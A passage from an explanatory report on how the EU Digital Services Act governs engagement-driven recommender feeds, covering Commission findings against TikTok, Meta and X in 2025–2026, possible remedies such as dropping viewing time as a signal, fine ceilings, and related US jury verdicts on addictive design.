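| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. |

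Article 27 requires an explanation but no numbers, so a company can comply without publishing its weights. Article 38 doesn't require the version without profiling to be the default. Few people change a default, so this option probably affects few feeds, though it gives auditors a useful comparison.

Articles 34 and 35 cover more, because they apply to the effects of a design whatever the reason for it. The Commission therefore doesn't have to decide which of the three explanations is right. A company must reduce the risk whether it made an honest mistake or knew what it was doing. The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) and to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks (Article 40).

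### Enforcement and lawsuits by late 2026

The Commission has begun to use these powers, but by early November 2026 its cases about engagement-driven ranking had reached only preliminary findings. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over what outsiders can check rather than what its ranking rewards. Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?* ("Is TikTok in danger in Europe?") gives the grounds as misleading blue ticks, an inadequate advert database, and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

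The cases about design came next. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. Duffy writes that the Commission listed personalised recommendations among the features at fault, along with autoplay, endless feeds and notifications. Meta disagreed and pointed to the protections it had added for teenagers.

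The November finding about TikTok comes closest to addressing the utility function itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the remedies the Commission is considering include relying more on explicit preferences, making the controls easier to find, and no longer using viewing time as a signal.

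A regulator who imposed the last of these would be editing part of the specification. The rule would help someone who can't stop watching videos about dieting but has asked not to see them. But it would also discard the main evidence about the great majority of people, who never press anything. The feed would then depend more on likes, comments and shares, which have caused problems on Facebook and X. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that stops later viewing from cancelling a request to see less of a subject.

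TikTok can now respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Duffy puts Meta's maximum at more than $12 billion. The risk of a fine this large changes Δr, so a company may adopt improvements for users that it would otherwise have refused.

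American cases have addressed intent. *K.G.M. v. Meta* was decided against Meta and Google in March 2026, and Duffy mentions two jury verdicts that year that Meta intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases that covered many of the same features as the Commission's. She doesn't name them, and *K.G.M.* may be one of them. These verdicts favour conflict of interest as an explanation, at least for those products and users. But they concern whole products, and a jury that blames a combination of autoplay, notifications and recommendations hasn't determined how much of the harm came from the ranking.

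Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* mentions that TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million in an American case, but that case was about children's privacy, not design. Campaigners often treat it as settled that the design is deliberate. In Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, Ava Lee of the group People vs Big Tech says that TikTok's addictive design "is not an accident, it's a business model". She may be right, but the strongest evidence would be a record of TikTok rejecting a change it knew would help users, and neither TikTok nor the Commission has published one.
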